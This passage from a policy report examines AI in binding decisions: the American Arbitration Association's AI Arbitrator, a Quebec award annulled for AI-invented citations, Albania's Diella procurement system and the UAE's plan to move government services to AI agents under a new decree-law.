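Consent therefore makes it easier to use an AI system for binding decisions in arbitration than in a public authority. Austria and Germany needed legislation before an office could automate a decision, while two companies may only need a clause in their contract. But the companies also give up the review that would catch most of the system's mistakes. A court can correct a benefits office's miscalculation of someone's income, but an arbitrator's award usually stands even if it miscalculates the cost of a roof.

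Consent to arbitration can also be indirect. The care facility in the Quebec case had to follow a dispute procedure that its association had negotiated with the health ministry, and that procedure limited the choice of arbitrator to ten names.

### From claim to signed award

The American system, called the AI Arbitrator, handles construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. It never has to decide whether a witness is telling the truth. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) and its web page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, describe the process:

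1. The claimant outlines the dispute and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to accept the AI process. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the fee, and a case that the parties had already agreed to bring to the association continues under its ordinary rules.
2. The claimant submits arguments, evidence and legal authorities, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies. Each has ten business days per submission.
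3. The system summarises each party's claims, exhibits and law, and the party checks the summary. It then produces an overview of the case with a timeline, and both parties can comment on it.
4. The system selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster. The association replaces the arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias.
5. The system summarises the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit. It then analyses them, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
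6. The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, signs it and issues it within five business days of the end of the parties' feedback. After that, the arbitrator can correct only clerical and calculation errors.

The check in step 3 is a good safeguard, and few public bodies offer anything like it. But the parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft award. A builder can correct a summary that gives the wrong date for an invoice, but cannot object that the system gave the invoice too little weight, just as Loomis could not challenge how COMPAS weighed the information about him.

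The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025). Svetlana Gitman, an official of the association, says the system is designed to "replicate a human judgment". Its drafts therefore largely reflect the values of the arbitrators who wrote the awards. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns that the drafts may favour certain contract clauses or industry practices if past awards consistently did. Outsiders can't easily check for such a pattern because awards are often confidential.

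### The claimed savings

The American Arbitration Association claims that the system cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%. In October 2025, before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed almost the same figures to "early testing". Its later web page calls them "early results". Neither page gives the number of cases or explains the comparison. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The October figures therefore cannot come from completed cases.

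The association also expects a typical case to take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, according to Bloomberg Government. That is a reduction of 50% at the lower ends of the ranges and 40% at the upper ends, about twice the other claim. The rules make this hard to achieve. The respondent's first ten business days and the three rounds of submissions add up to 40 business days, or eight weeks, before the parties comment on the overview and the arbitrator finishes the award. A case can end within 45 days of filing only if the parties submit their documents well before the deadlines. AI can speed up the reading and drafting, but much of the schedule is time for the parties to prepare their own arguments.

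In May 2026, the association planned to extend the system to other kinds of dispute later that year but had not yet named them (Lerner 2026, *Arbitration*). It also announced a Resolution Simulator for June, which gives one party a non-binding prediction based on that party's own documents. The association expects to eventually move into consumer and employment disputes, where consent is much weaker. A job applicant often has to sign the contract as it stands, whereas two construction firms can negotiate over a clause.

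### The award with invented authorities

The Quebec case began when Centre de Santé Osman, a private care facility, claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for beds it had kept available. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. Under the agreement, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late, without deciding whether the authority owed the money.

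Osman and ARIHQ asked the Superior Court to annul the award. They argued that the 90-day deadline violated public policy because Quebec's Civil Code forbids parties to change the limitation period set by law, which is three years for a breach of contract. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. Even if Jeanniot had misread the Code, a mistake of law is not a reason to annul an award unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles of public policy. This result did not, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar contractual deadline of 120 days for giving notice.

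Sheehan annulled the award anyway, on 22 April 2026, because of how Jeanniot had produced it. The award cited a legal scholar's article that nobody could find, as well as three court decisions and an arbitration award that did not exist. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The closest match to the cited award was a real tribunal decision about a statutory deadline, which did not support Jeanniot's point about contractual deadlines. These five were the only authorities behind his own reasoning, as the others appeared only in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

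The health authority replied that the use of AI is not a legal ground for annulment, and that the court needed an expert to establish that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan agreed that the law does not list AI but held that delegating the decision breached the agreed procedure. He did not need an expert, because a civil court decides on the balance of probabilities and anyone could see that the references led to other cases. He concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. The parties had to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, more than four years after the authority's final refusal.

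### Whoever decides must hear the case

The ban on delegation has several justifications. Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and experience, so they can expect that person to decide. They are also entitled to reasons, and writing those reasons tests the decision, because people often discover that a first impression was wrong when they try to explain it. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, partly to ensure that the award reflects only their own opinion. Sheehan added that people would lose confidence in arbitration if arbitrators delegated their task.

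He also cited an old maxim, "he who decides must hear", which is part of the right to be heard. If a party persuades the arbitrator at the hearing but someone who wasn't there writes the decision, the hearing was pointless. Osman and ARIHQ had withdrawn a separate claim that Jeanniot violated this right, so the maxim supported the ruling but was not the ground for it.

The maxim is harder to apply to the AI Arbitrator. The system processes everything the parties submit, so in a sense it has "heard" the case more completely than a busy person would. The human arbitrator has the power to decide, but the rules do not expressly require them to read the original documents, so they could rely on the summaries. An arbitrator who read only the summaries and the draft would decide without having fully heard the case.

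Under Sheehan's ruling, arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks, translators, help with citations and the notes of the parties' lawyers, and they may consult colleagues. They may also use AI, provided they remain responsible for the reasoning. An invented citation does not automatically invalidate an award. A court must consider how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the process and how much it affected the result. An award might survive if AI played a minimal part or the false reference concerned a side issue.

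According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself, based on his own assessment, and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities. He admitted that he had not checked them.

If this is true, "delegation" is not quite the right word for what he did. The invented cases show that he failed to check the authorities, but he could still have reached the conclusion himself. His account also means that the authorities in the award were not his reasons, since he reached his conclusion before he had them. Sheehan's other argument applies even on this account. A proper check of the cases might have made Jeanniot reconsider, which was a real possibility since another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently.

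Courts elsewhere might have kept the award. In England, a challenger must show that the irregularity caused substantial injustice, so the award could survive if the arbitrator would have reached the same result without the false citations. Quebec's real case law on notice periods would have helped the health authority argue this. Horton doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award in the United States. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but an American court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

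The ruling may still influence courts abroad. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that the ground Sheehan used closely matches provisions in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, and in a United Nations model law that many countries have adopted.

### When the citations are real

Osman and ARIHQ could prove their case because the AI tool had made obvious mistakes. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no such mistakes. Suppose another arbitrator uploads the whole file to a capable model, asks which party should win and why, checks that every citation is real, and signs the answer. That arbitrator would have delegated far more than Jeanniot says he delegated, but the award would not show it.

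This will probably become the more common situation as models improve and legal AI tools draw on databases of real cases. The ruling gives arbitrators a strong reason to check citations but much less reason to do their own thinking.

Other evidence would be hard to get. Arbitration is confidential, so nobody knows how many arbitrators use AI. Deliberations are also kept secret to protect the arbitrator from outside influence, which makes it difficult to ask how he reached his decision. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI. Such a record could help an arbitrator defend an award, but a dishonest arbitrator could leave things out. Logs from the AI provider would be more reliable and could show whether the arbitrator asked for a translation or a verdict, though a court would need a way to examine them without exposing all his deliberations.

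In January 2026, California's Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The ban would face the same problem of proof. Horton also thinks a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with the federal arbitration statute, which protects the parties' freedom to choose their procedure.

### What consent changes

The AI Arbitrator does openly much of what an arbitrator might do in secret.

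| | AI Arbitrator | ARIHQ case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the parties agree to the use of AI? | Yes, both | No |
| Who chose the human arbitrator? | The AI system, from the association's roster | The parties, from a list of ten |
| Could the parties correct the AI's work? | Its summaries, but not its analysis or draft | No |
| What could a losing party complain about? | That the arbitrator skipped the promised review | That the arbitrator delegated the decision |

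Under the association's rules, the parties expressly consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human reviews and finalises, so they can hardly object later that AI helped to decide. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* concludes from the Quebec ruling that an arbitrator may not delegate a power that the parties entrusted to him personally. The parties themselves may entrust some or all of that power to an AI system, it argues, and a court would then have very little room to annul the award.

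Some jurisdictions may not let parties entrust an arbitration entirely to an AI system. French law allows only a natural person to be an arbitrator. Amy Schmitz, a law professor in Ohio, questions whether American courts would enforce an award that no human had approved. The association's system avoids this problem by having a person sign every award.

Consent also makes it acceptable to delegate some tasks that professional guidance would otherwise discourage delegating. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators advises arbitrators not to give AI tasks such as legal analysis or applying the law to the facts if this could influence the decision. The AI Arbitrator does both, and the parties know it. This seems a reasonable choice for two companies with a small dispute over an invoice, especially since, unlike the welfare applicants in Amsterdam's pilot, either company can refuse and still have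 an ordinary arbitration.

But the parties agreed to a procedure that includes human review, and they would not receive that review if the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it. On Sheehan's reasoning, that could be a serious breach too. The losing party would struggle to prove it, though, because the parties never see the draft and promise under the rules not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify.

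Public courts cannot rely on this kind of consent, because people do not choose their judge and a defendant may not want a trial at all. Court guidelines therefore keep the judge as the decision-maker. China's Supreme People's Court stated in an opinion of December 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place, and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals also treat AI as an aid to judges, not a substitute. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines of 2024, which Sheehan quoted, forbid judges to delegate decisions to a computer program, however capable it is. Overreliance on AI may be as hard to detect in a judge as in an arbitrator, but a losing party can usually appeal a judge's decision, and a higher court can correct a wrong result without knowing how the judge reached it.

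### Does a signature prove judgement?

The award was formally Jeanniot's, but Sheehan still found that he had delegated it. A signature doesn't show how much thought the signer gave a decision. In Australia's Pintarich case, the majority likewise found that no decision had been made, despite an official letter. Sheehan also distinguished earlier rulings on Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian visa officers use to view applications. In those cases, the Federal Court had rejected challenges to visa decisions because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had decided.

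The association says that the human arbitrator who signs the award remains accountable, but its rules protect both the arbitrator and the association from liability for anything they do or fail to do in the case. Arbitrators commonly have this protection so that losing parties can't harass them with lawsuits, but in an ordinary arbitration they have usually written the award themselves. Here the arbitrator may have signed the AI's draft unchanged, and a party who lost because of a mistake in it can neither appeal nor claim damages from the arbitrator or the association.

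The association's process gives the arbitrator some real influence, because the arbitrator is trained to review the system's work, can edit the list of issues before the analysis and can rewrite the whole award. This is better than only signing a finished draft. But the arbitrator sees the system's analysis before having to form an independent view, which invites automation bias. Gorer fears that arbitrators will review the system's conclusions instead of reaching their own.

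Money and time could add to the pressure. The claimant's $2,500 fee has to cover both the association's administrative costs and the arbitrator's pay. Even if all of it went to an arbitrator who charges $500 an hour, it would pay for only five hours. That may be enough for a simple dispute over an invoice, but not for independently reviewing hundreds of pages of plans and correspondence.

The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, a commentary from May 2026, mentions the objection that arbitrators will rubber-stamp the drafts. The commentator prefers "not to be cynical" and expects arbitrators to be extra vigilant because they know they are in an important experiment. They may well be careful with the first few awards, but they are less likely to be as careful with the five-hundredth, after hundreds of drafts that looked fine.

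The association could test whether arbitrators review the drafts properly. Publishing how often they change a draft's outcome would help a little, but a low rate could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that nobody reads them closely. A better test would give arbitrators drafts for old cases with known awards. Some drafts would contain deliberate mistakes, such as an invoice counted twice or a clause that is not in the contract, and the association would measure how many the arbitrators catch in the time they normally have. In live cases, it could ask arbitrators to record a provisional view before they see the system's analysis, and give the parties the draft along with the final award. A losing party could then see what the arbitrator changed, and would have some evidence if the promised review never took place.

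## Albania: a virtual minister for public procurement

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would judge the bids for all public tenders, and gave it a seat in his cabinet. Companies that bid for a public contract have to accept whoever the state appoints to judge the bids, whereas two construction firms in a dispute can refuse the AI Arbitrator and have a person decide instead. Fourteen months after the announcement, Rama's government presented a different plan, in which AI supports every step and people make the decisions. There is no public evidence that Diella awarded a contract in between.

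### How a tender works and where corruption enters

Suppose a ministry wants a new records system. Officials write a specification, which states what they need and which companies may bid. They set a price limit and reject any bid above it. They publish the tender, and companies submit bids by a deadline. A committee scores the bids against the published criteria. The company with the highest score gets the contract, and the other bidders can complain.

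A corrupt official can interfere at any of these steps. A specification that demands five earlier contracts with the state may exclude every company but one. A generous price limit leaves room for a kickback. A short deadline favours a company that knew about the tender beforehand. Transparency International's *Contract for energy assets worth €41 million under investigation for irregularities* reports that in January 2022 Albania's state electricity corporation kept a tender for leasing power equipment open for three days, although the law required ten even in an emergency, and that only two companies bid.

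The criteria can determine the winner even if the committee scores every bid honestly. In a hypothetical example, company A bids €700,000 and scores 70 out of 100 for quality, while company B bids €900,000 and scores 95. A common method gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and the others proportionally fewer, so B gets 78 for price.

| Weights | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Price 70%, quality 30% | 91 | 83 |
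| Price 30%, quality 70% | 79 | 90 |

Both sets of weights are defensible, so an official who knows roughly what each company will offer can choose the winner by choosing the weights, without changing any bids.

Officials and companies may also settle the result before anyone opens the bids. Prosecutors accuse Belinda Balluku, a former deputy prime minister, of doing this with a €450 million ring road. Vox News' *Almost zero competition in the 450 million Euro Grand Ring Road project* describes messages that prosecutors say show the winners were already fixed. She allegedly told a consortium which of seven tenders to compete for, four days before the bids were due to be opened. International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025) records that prosecutors had already charged her in October 2025 over a €190 million tunnel. Tirana Times' *Former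 Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026) puts the contracts in question at €400 million. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

### The announcement and the decree

Rama was already considering a ministry run by AI in August 2025, according to OECD's *Albania Proposes AI-Run Ministry to Combat Corruption* (2025). On 11 September he presented his new cabinet, with the AI system Diella as the member responsible for procurement. Diella would "manage and award all public tenders" in which the government hires private companies, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). The law firm Akin Gump, in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), described the task as assessing each bid independently and objectively.

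*Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reported that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" because Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. He later called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to be completely fair, in a New York Times story translated by the Kosovo news outlet Koha. The argument has some force in a small country, where the official who scores a bid may well know the bidder's family.

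When President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama, Article 3 of the decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella, the virtual minister, according to Tirana Times. A named person is therefore accountable for the system, unlike in most of the frameworks in earlier sections.

Critics objected that a minister must be a person. Article 103 of Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible for parliament to become a minister, and only citizens are eligible. Ministers also take an oath and can be dismissed or prosecuted, which would mean little for a program. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites the phrase "avatar democracy" in its commentary on the accountability problem.

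The decree offers a way around this objection. If Rama is responsible, Diella can legally be his tool and "minister" only a title. But then Diella has no power of its own to award a contract, and a statute would have to settle whose decision an automatic award is. Australian statutes usually treat the system's output as the decision of a nominated person. Being responsible for running a system is not quite the same as being treated as the person who made its decisions. If no official had considered a tender, a company that lost it might have to argue, as in Pintarich, over whether anyone had made a decision at all. The dispute over Diella's status does not appear to have produced a court ruling.

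### What Diella has done

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's portal for online services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The chatbot answered questions and guided people to the right service, and later gained a voice and an animated figure in traditional dress. By mid-2025 it had helped people obtain about 36,000 documents, which the portal's existing software produced. This work has little in common with judging bids.

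Making Diella a minister seems to have changed its publicity more than the system itself. On 18 September 2025 Rama played parliament a video of the avatar delivering a scripted promise to help people and not replace them. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". In August 2026 IntelliNews still described monitoring purchases and evaluating tenders as tasks Diella would eventually help with.

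Outsiders know who supplied the technology but not much else. Semanaj told DW that they do not know what data Diella relies on or who is responsible for maintaining it. An AKSHI official told AP that up-to-date models would "guarantee accuracy", which no current model can do, and the agency does not appear to have published any tests. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but it has not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders, let alone how a losing company could challenge its assessment. Journalists have had almost nothing to test with Diella, whereas they could find faults in Amsterdam's Smart Check because the city gave them a model, a threshold and results to examine.

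Joining the EU, which Albania hopes to do by 2030, would not necessarily change this, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include evaluating public tenders.

### The investigation of AKSHI

Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy. Karçanaj and her deputy were put under house arrest. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that prosecutors accuse the businessmen Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj of creating a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders, partly through violence and hostage-taking. Both men initially escaped arrest. Police caught Agasi in Durrës on 26 August 2026, according to Tirana Times (2026).

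The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, examined what the case means for Diella, and IntelliNews summarises its findings. Prosecutors say that senior AKSHI officials rigged tenders for the group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies face charges, but by mid-August prosecutors had not indicted any of them. The tenders in question do not include Diella's development.

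Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If this is true, the group targeted the appeals process, the one safeguard that depends on an outsider.

When the New York Times asked Rama about the case, he replied that people would have to wait and see, according to Koha. That is a fair answer about the accused, who may be innocent, but it is less satisfactory about AKSHI, the agency that prosecutors are investigating. AKSHI reports directly to Rama, as Anliker notes in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, and Rama is also responsible for Diella.

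### Would an incorruptible evaluator be enough?

Software could make some kinds of corruption harder. A simple program without AI could block a tender from closing after three days when the law requires ten. A language model could compare a new specification with thousands of older ones and flag a requirement that only one supplier can meet. It could also flag price limits that look too high. Tirana Times reports that companies with AKSHI contracts tend to have very high profits relative to their revenue, the sort of pattern such a check might have picked up.

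But Rama's promise concerned the evaluation of bids, and much of the alleged corruption happened at other stages. If the winners of the ring road tenders were agreed in advance, a machine that scored the bids correctly would still have given the contracts to the companies the minister had picked. In the invented tender above, a perfect evaluator still chooses company B if someone sets the weights in its favour. Making the evaluator immune to threats also does not help a bidder who is afraid to appeal.

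Central automation may even give a corrupt insider more power. A bribed committee member can affect one tender and has to get the result past colleagues, whereas someone who can change a national system's instructions or data can affect every tender, and the results will look impartial. This is a practical concern in Albania because AKSHI runs the state's digital infrastructure, although prosecutors have not accused anyone of tampering with Diella.

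Supporters could reply that tenders run by people have the same weakness, and that software at least leaves a record. This is a good reply if someone other than AKSHI and the prime minister's office keeps the record. The alleged scheme came to light because Albania has prosecutors who can investigate the prime minister's agency. An EU report quoted by Koha credits their unit, created in 2019, with "positive results" against high-level corruption. On the evidence so far, the unit has done more against rigged tenders than Diella has.

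### The model of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Rama was in Paris, still aiming for procurement carried out entirely with AI, according to 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. On 17 November, his government presented a new model of centralised procurement, as Kalemi (2026) reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, states that technology will support every step of the process while humans continue to make the decisions.

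Under the model, a specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, will plan and run tenders for ministries with help from UNOPS, the United Nations' procurement agency. AI will analyse risks, help draft the tender documents and support the procedure that follows. Companies will no longer have to collect certificates, because Diella will draw on a virtual file for each business, linked to more than 40 public registers. That would save honest bidders a lot of work, but a false entry in one register could disqualify a company, so bidders would need a quick way to see and correct their files.

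Most of this does not exist yet. According to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the electronic system, and he announced a second assistant, Gjoni. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that when the Operator signed its six-month support agreement with UNOPS, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

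Rama cited speed, security, transparency, lower costs and European standards as reasons for the model. He presented it as the next step in a successful reform rather than a retreat from the first announcement. He said tenders negotiated without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU, and small and medium-sized companies won 93% of contracts.

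These figures suggest that tenders have become more competitive in form, but they cannot establish that the competition is real. A tender with several bidders counts as competitive even if the winner was agreed in advance. The 93% is also a share of contracts, not of money, so a €190 million tunnel counts the same as an order for office chairs. Rama compared procurement scandals to a failed operation that makes the news while 60,000 successful ones do not. The comparison is weak because people usually notice a failed operation, but a well-rigged tender looks legitimate.

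If people keep making the decisions, Diella is a decision-support system and most of the constitutional difficulty disappears. The United Arab Emirates, by comparison, plans to move half of its government services to AI agents. But Rama's original argument no longer holds, because the officials who decide can still favour their relatives. Combining the system's ranking with a human decision could work better than using either alone. A bribed official will find it harder to hide the favour if the system records its ranking before the committee meets and the committee has to explain in writing why it chose another company.

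Rama's speech leaves it unclear whether the model works this way. He said that Diella would supervise specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, which sounds as if the system will check the officials who are supposed to control it. Committee members will need to know whether they may overrule its ranking, and an official who follows a manipulated ranking should not be able to blame Diella.

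## The United Arab Emirates: half of government services moved to AI agents

Albania now plans to leave decisions on public contracts to people, but the United Arab Emirates wants AI to do far more than advise. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The aim is "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. On 8 December the government announced a decree-law under which AI may assist federal authorities but not replace them. The programme is compatible with the law only if people can do much of their oversight after an agent has acted, which the law appears to allow.

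### How an agent differs from a chatbot

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps by itself, often by operating other software. A chatbot can tell someone which permits a café needs, whereas an agent could apply for them. In an example from Aletihad (2026), a new business could automatically trigger licensing, compliance checks, documents for the bank, visa steps and renewal reminders. The owner would use a single interface instead of dealing with each department.

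Mistakes can spread the same way. Suppose the agent confuses a café owner with a namesake who has an unpaid fine. The compliance check fails, the agent refuses the licence, and her cook's visa application fails because the café has no licence. In the housing example, the mistake led to one wrong letter, but here a second department acts on it before anyone notices. Rare mistakes also add up over several steps. If an agent gets each of five steps right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, nearly one application in ten will contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%).

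### Who runs the programme

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice-president and deputy prime minister, oversees the programme. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce implementing it, and by May he was titled chairman of the project's Executive Committee. A National Committee for the Agentic AI Project organises workshops for federal officials, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

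The Cabinet then approved a framework for the ministries (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). Each ministry or federal body forms a team under its minister or head to set targets and choose progress indicators. The first phase covers selected services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public.

At a retreat for more than 400 senior officials in May, Al Gergawi divided the work into five tracks. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) lists them.

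| Track | Leader | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ohood Al Roumi, minister of state for government development | Train all 80,000 federal employees |
| Technology and data | Omar Al Olama, minister of state for AI | Approved systems, adoption procedures and secure infrastructure |
| Internal operations | Maryam Al Hammadi, secretary general of the Cabinet | Move 50% of operations to agents |
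| Strategy and governance | Huda Al Hashimi, deputy minister of Cabinet affairs | Make complex decisions ten times as fast and 100% more accurate |
| Public services | Mohammed bin Tuleiah, assistant minister of Cabinet affairs | Move 50% of services to agents |

The internal operations are human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit. Auditors would normally help check whether the other agents work properly, so moving half of their work to agents could remove a safeguard.

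A fuller strategy followed on 25 November. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the strategy aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half, improve the quality and accuracy of the results by 90%, and keep at least 90% of the agents on secure government infrastructure. A shared platform called FedAI will give ministries access to models and tools, and 17 partners had joined it by 27 November.

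### Judging ministers on speed

When announcing the programme, the prime minister also said the government would assess ministers, directors general and their organisations on their ability to adopt the change, their speed and their mastery of AI tools. Employees' training in AI will count towards promotions, appointments and performance reviews.

This pressure is useful because a minister gets the blame if a new system fails but seldom gets much credit for a shorter queue, so without it many would wait for someone else to go first. But the same pressure applies when waiting would be right. Suppose that a month before the deadline, a ministry has moved 51% of its services to agents, and a test shows that one agent wrongly rejects 3% of visa renewals. If the minister suspends the agent, the ministry may miss its target, whereas the wrong rejections may never appear in the minister's assessment.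 Amsterdam's alderman could end Smart Check more easily because the city had made it a condition that the model must not discriminate.

The team that has to reach the target also chooses how to measure it, a conflict of interest also found in Canada's impact assessments. The April announcement does not define what counts as half of the government's services. A ministry with one service that handles 500,000 applications a year and 39 that handle a few hundred each could move 20 of the small ones and report 50%, even though those 20 handle only a small share of its applications. It could also count services in which an agent plays only a minor part.

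The accuracy targets are also hard to interpret. If officials now get 80 of every 100 decisions right, a 100% improvement would mean getting 160 right, which is impossible. The target makes sense only as a 100% reduction in mistakes, which would leave none. Read the same way, November's 90% would cut mistakes from 20 in 100 to two. To tell whether it had met either target, the government would first need to know how many decisions are wrong now. Amsterdam learned its own error rate only by testing its caseworkers.

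Mondaq's *Smart legislation with human oversight* describes a 2024 government charter on AI that calls for transparency, accountability, privacy and the primacy of the public interest. The charter is not binding, according to the AI Justice Atlas. Officials' careers, however, may depend on meeting the adoption targets, so ministries have a clearer incentive to choose a fast agent over a slower, more careful one.

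### The agents already at work

In May Al Gergawi said that his ministry was running about 140 AI agents. The Week's *Human-centric AI* reports that the government has since launched a first group of agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, and that more than 50 federal bodies have taken part in workshops. These uses differ greatly in risk, because a mistake by a technical support agent may waste an employee's afternoon, while one by a tax agent could start an audit of a company that has done nothing wrong.

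Neither account gives error rates, the number of cases the agents handle, or how often staff overrule them. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* describes aims and preparations, not results. The number of agents, 140, is also a poor measure of progress towards the 50% target, since one agent might only sort emails while another handles every step of issuing a licence.

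The Cabinet has had an AI adviser since September, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026). The public will get an agent called Mira in March 2027. The headline of Aletihad's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد «ميرة» المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) calls Mira the single and exclusive platform for federal services. If that is accurate, people who would rather not use an agent may have little choice.

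### What the decree-law requires

Emarat Al Youm's *حكومة الإمارات تصدر مرسوماً بقانون اتحادي* (2026) carries the state news agency's full report on the decree-law. The law lets federal bodies use AI to exercise their powers and make decisions without lawmakers having to amend each statute. Germany's section 35a, by contrast, requires permission for each type of decision. The Emirati method is much quicker, but it does not require lawmakers to consider whether a particular decision, such as cancelling a residence permit, is suitable for an agent.

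Under the decree-law, using AI does not transfer or delegate an authority's powers, and the authority remains responsible. AI may not replace the authority in exercising discretion, though it may analyse the case and recommend a result. Federal bodies also have several duties:

- They must assess and classify the risks before and during use, and check that the system suits the task.
- They must provide human review and oversight in proportion to the use, its risks and the system's autonomy.
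- They must tell a person when AI played a substantial part in preparing a decision or action that has legal effects for that person, subject to secrecy and security.
- They must limit the system's access to data to the authorised purpose and protect the data against misuse.

The law covers federal bodies, their committees, and outside organisations or people who perform government tasks for them. It does not apply to private companies' own use of AI or to the country's free zones, though the Cabinet may regulate AI in some professions that federal bodies supervise.

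A less obvious exception covers AI that only produces content, analyses information or makes suggestions. The law applies only if the system can independently determine the course of the work or carry out actions with other tools. It would therefore probably not cover COMPAS, Smart Check or a model that recommends refusing the housing allowance, even if the caseworker signs everything the model suggests. A ministry could avoid the duties by having an employee give the final approval, whereas Canada's directive also covers systems that only assist an official.

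The decree-law preserves rights to complain, object, appeal or request a review only where another law already grants them. Emarat Al Youm does not mention a duty to explain the AI's output. The café owner might therefore learn that an agent had helped to refuse her licence, but not that it had confused her with someone else.

The report does not specify a start date or penalties. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) also explains that the Cabinet still has to issue the general rules on using, evaluating and supervising the systems.

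### What an agent may do before a person looks

The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) correctly reports that the law requires human review of AI-generated decisions, but this does not seem to mean that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. According to Emarat Al Youm, the law allows different forms of oversight unless another statute expressly forbids automating the decision or action. That exception would have little purpose if a person always had to approve the decision first.

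A federal body could therefore supervise the café agent in several ways. An official could approve every step, which would probably save little time. She could approve only refusals, or the agent could act alone while she checked a sample of cases the following week. The only firm limit is that the agent may not replace an authority's discretion, though it may prepare the recommendation. For decisions under fixed rules, the type of supervision depends on the Cabinet's rules and each body's assessment of the risk.

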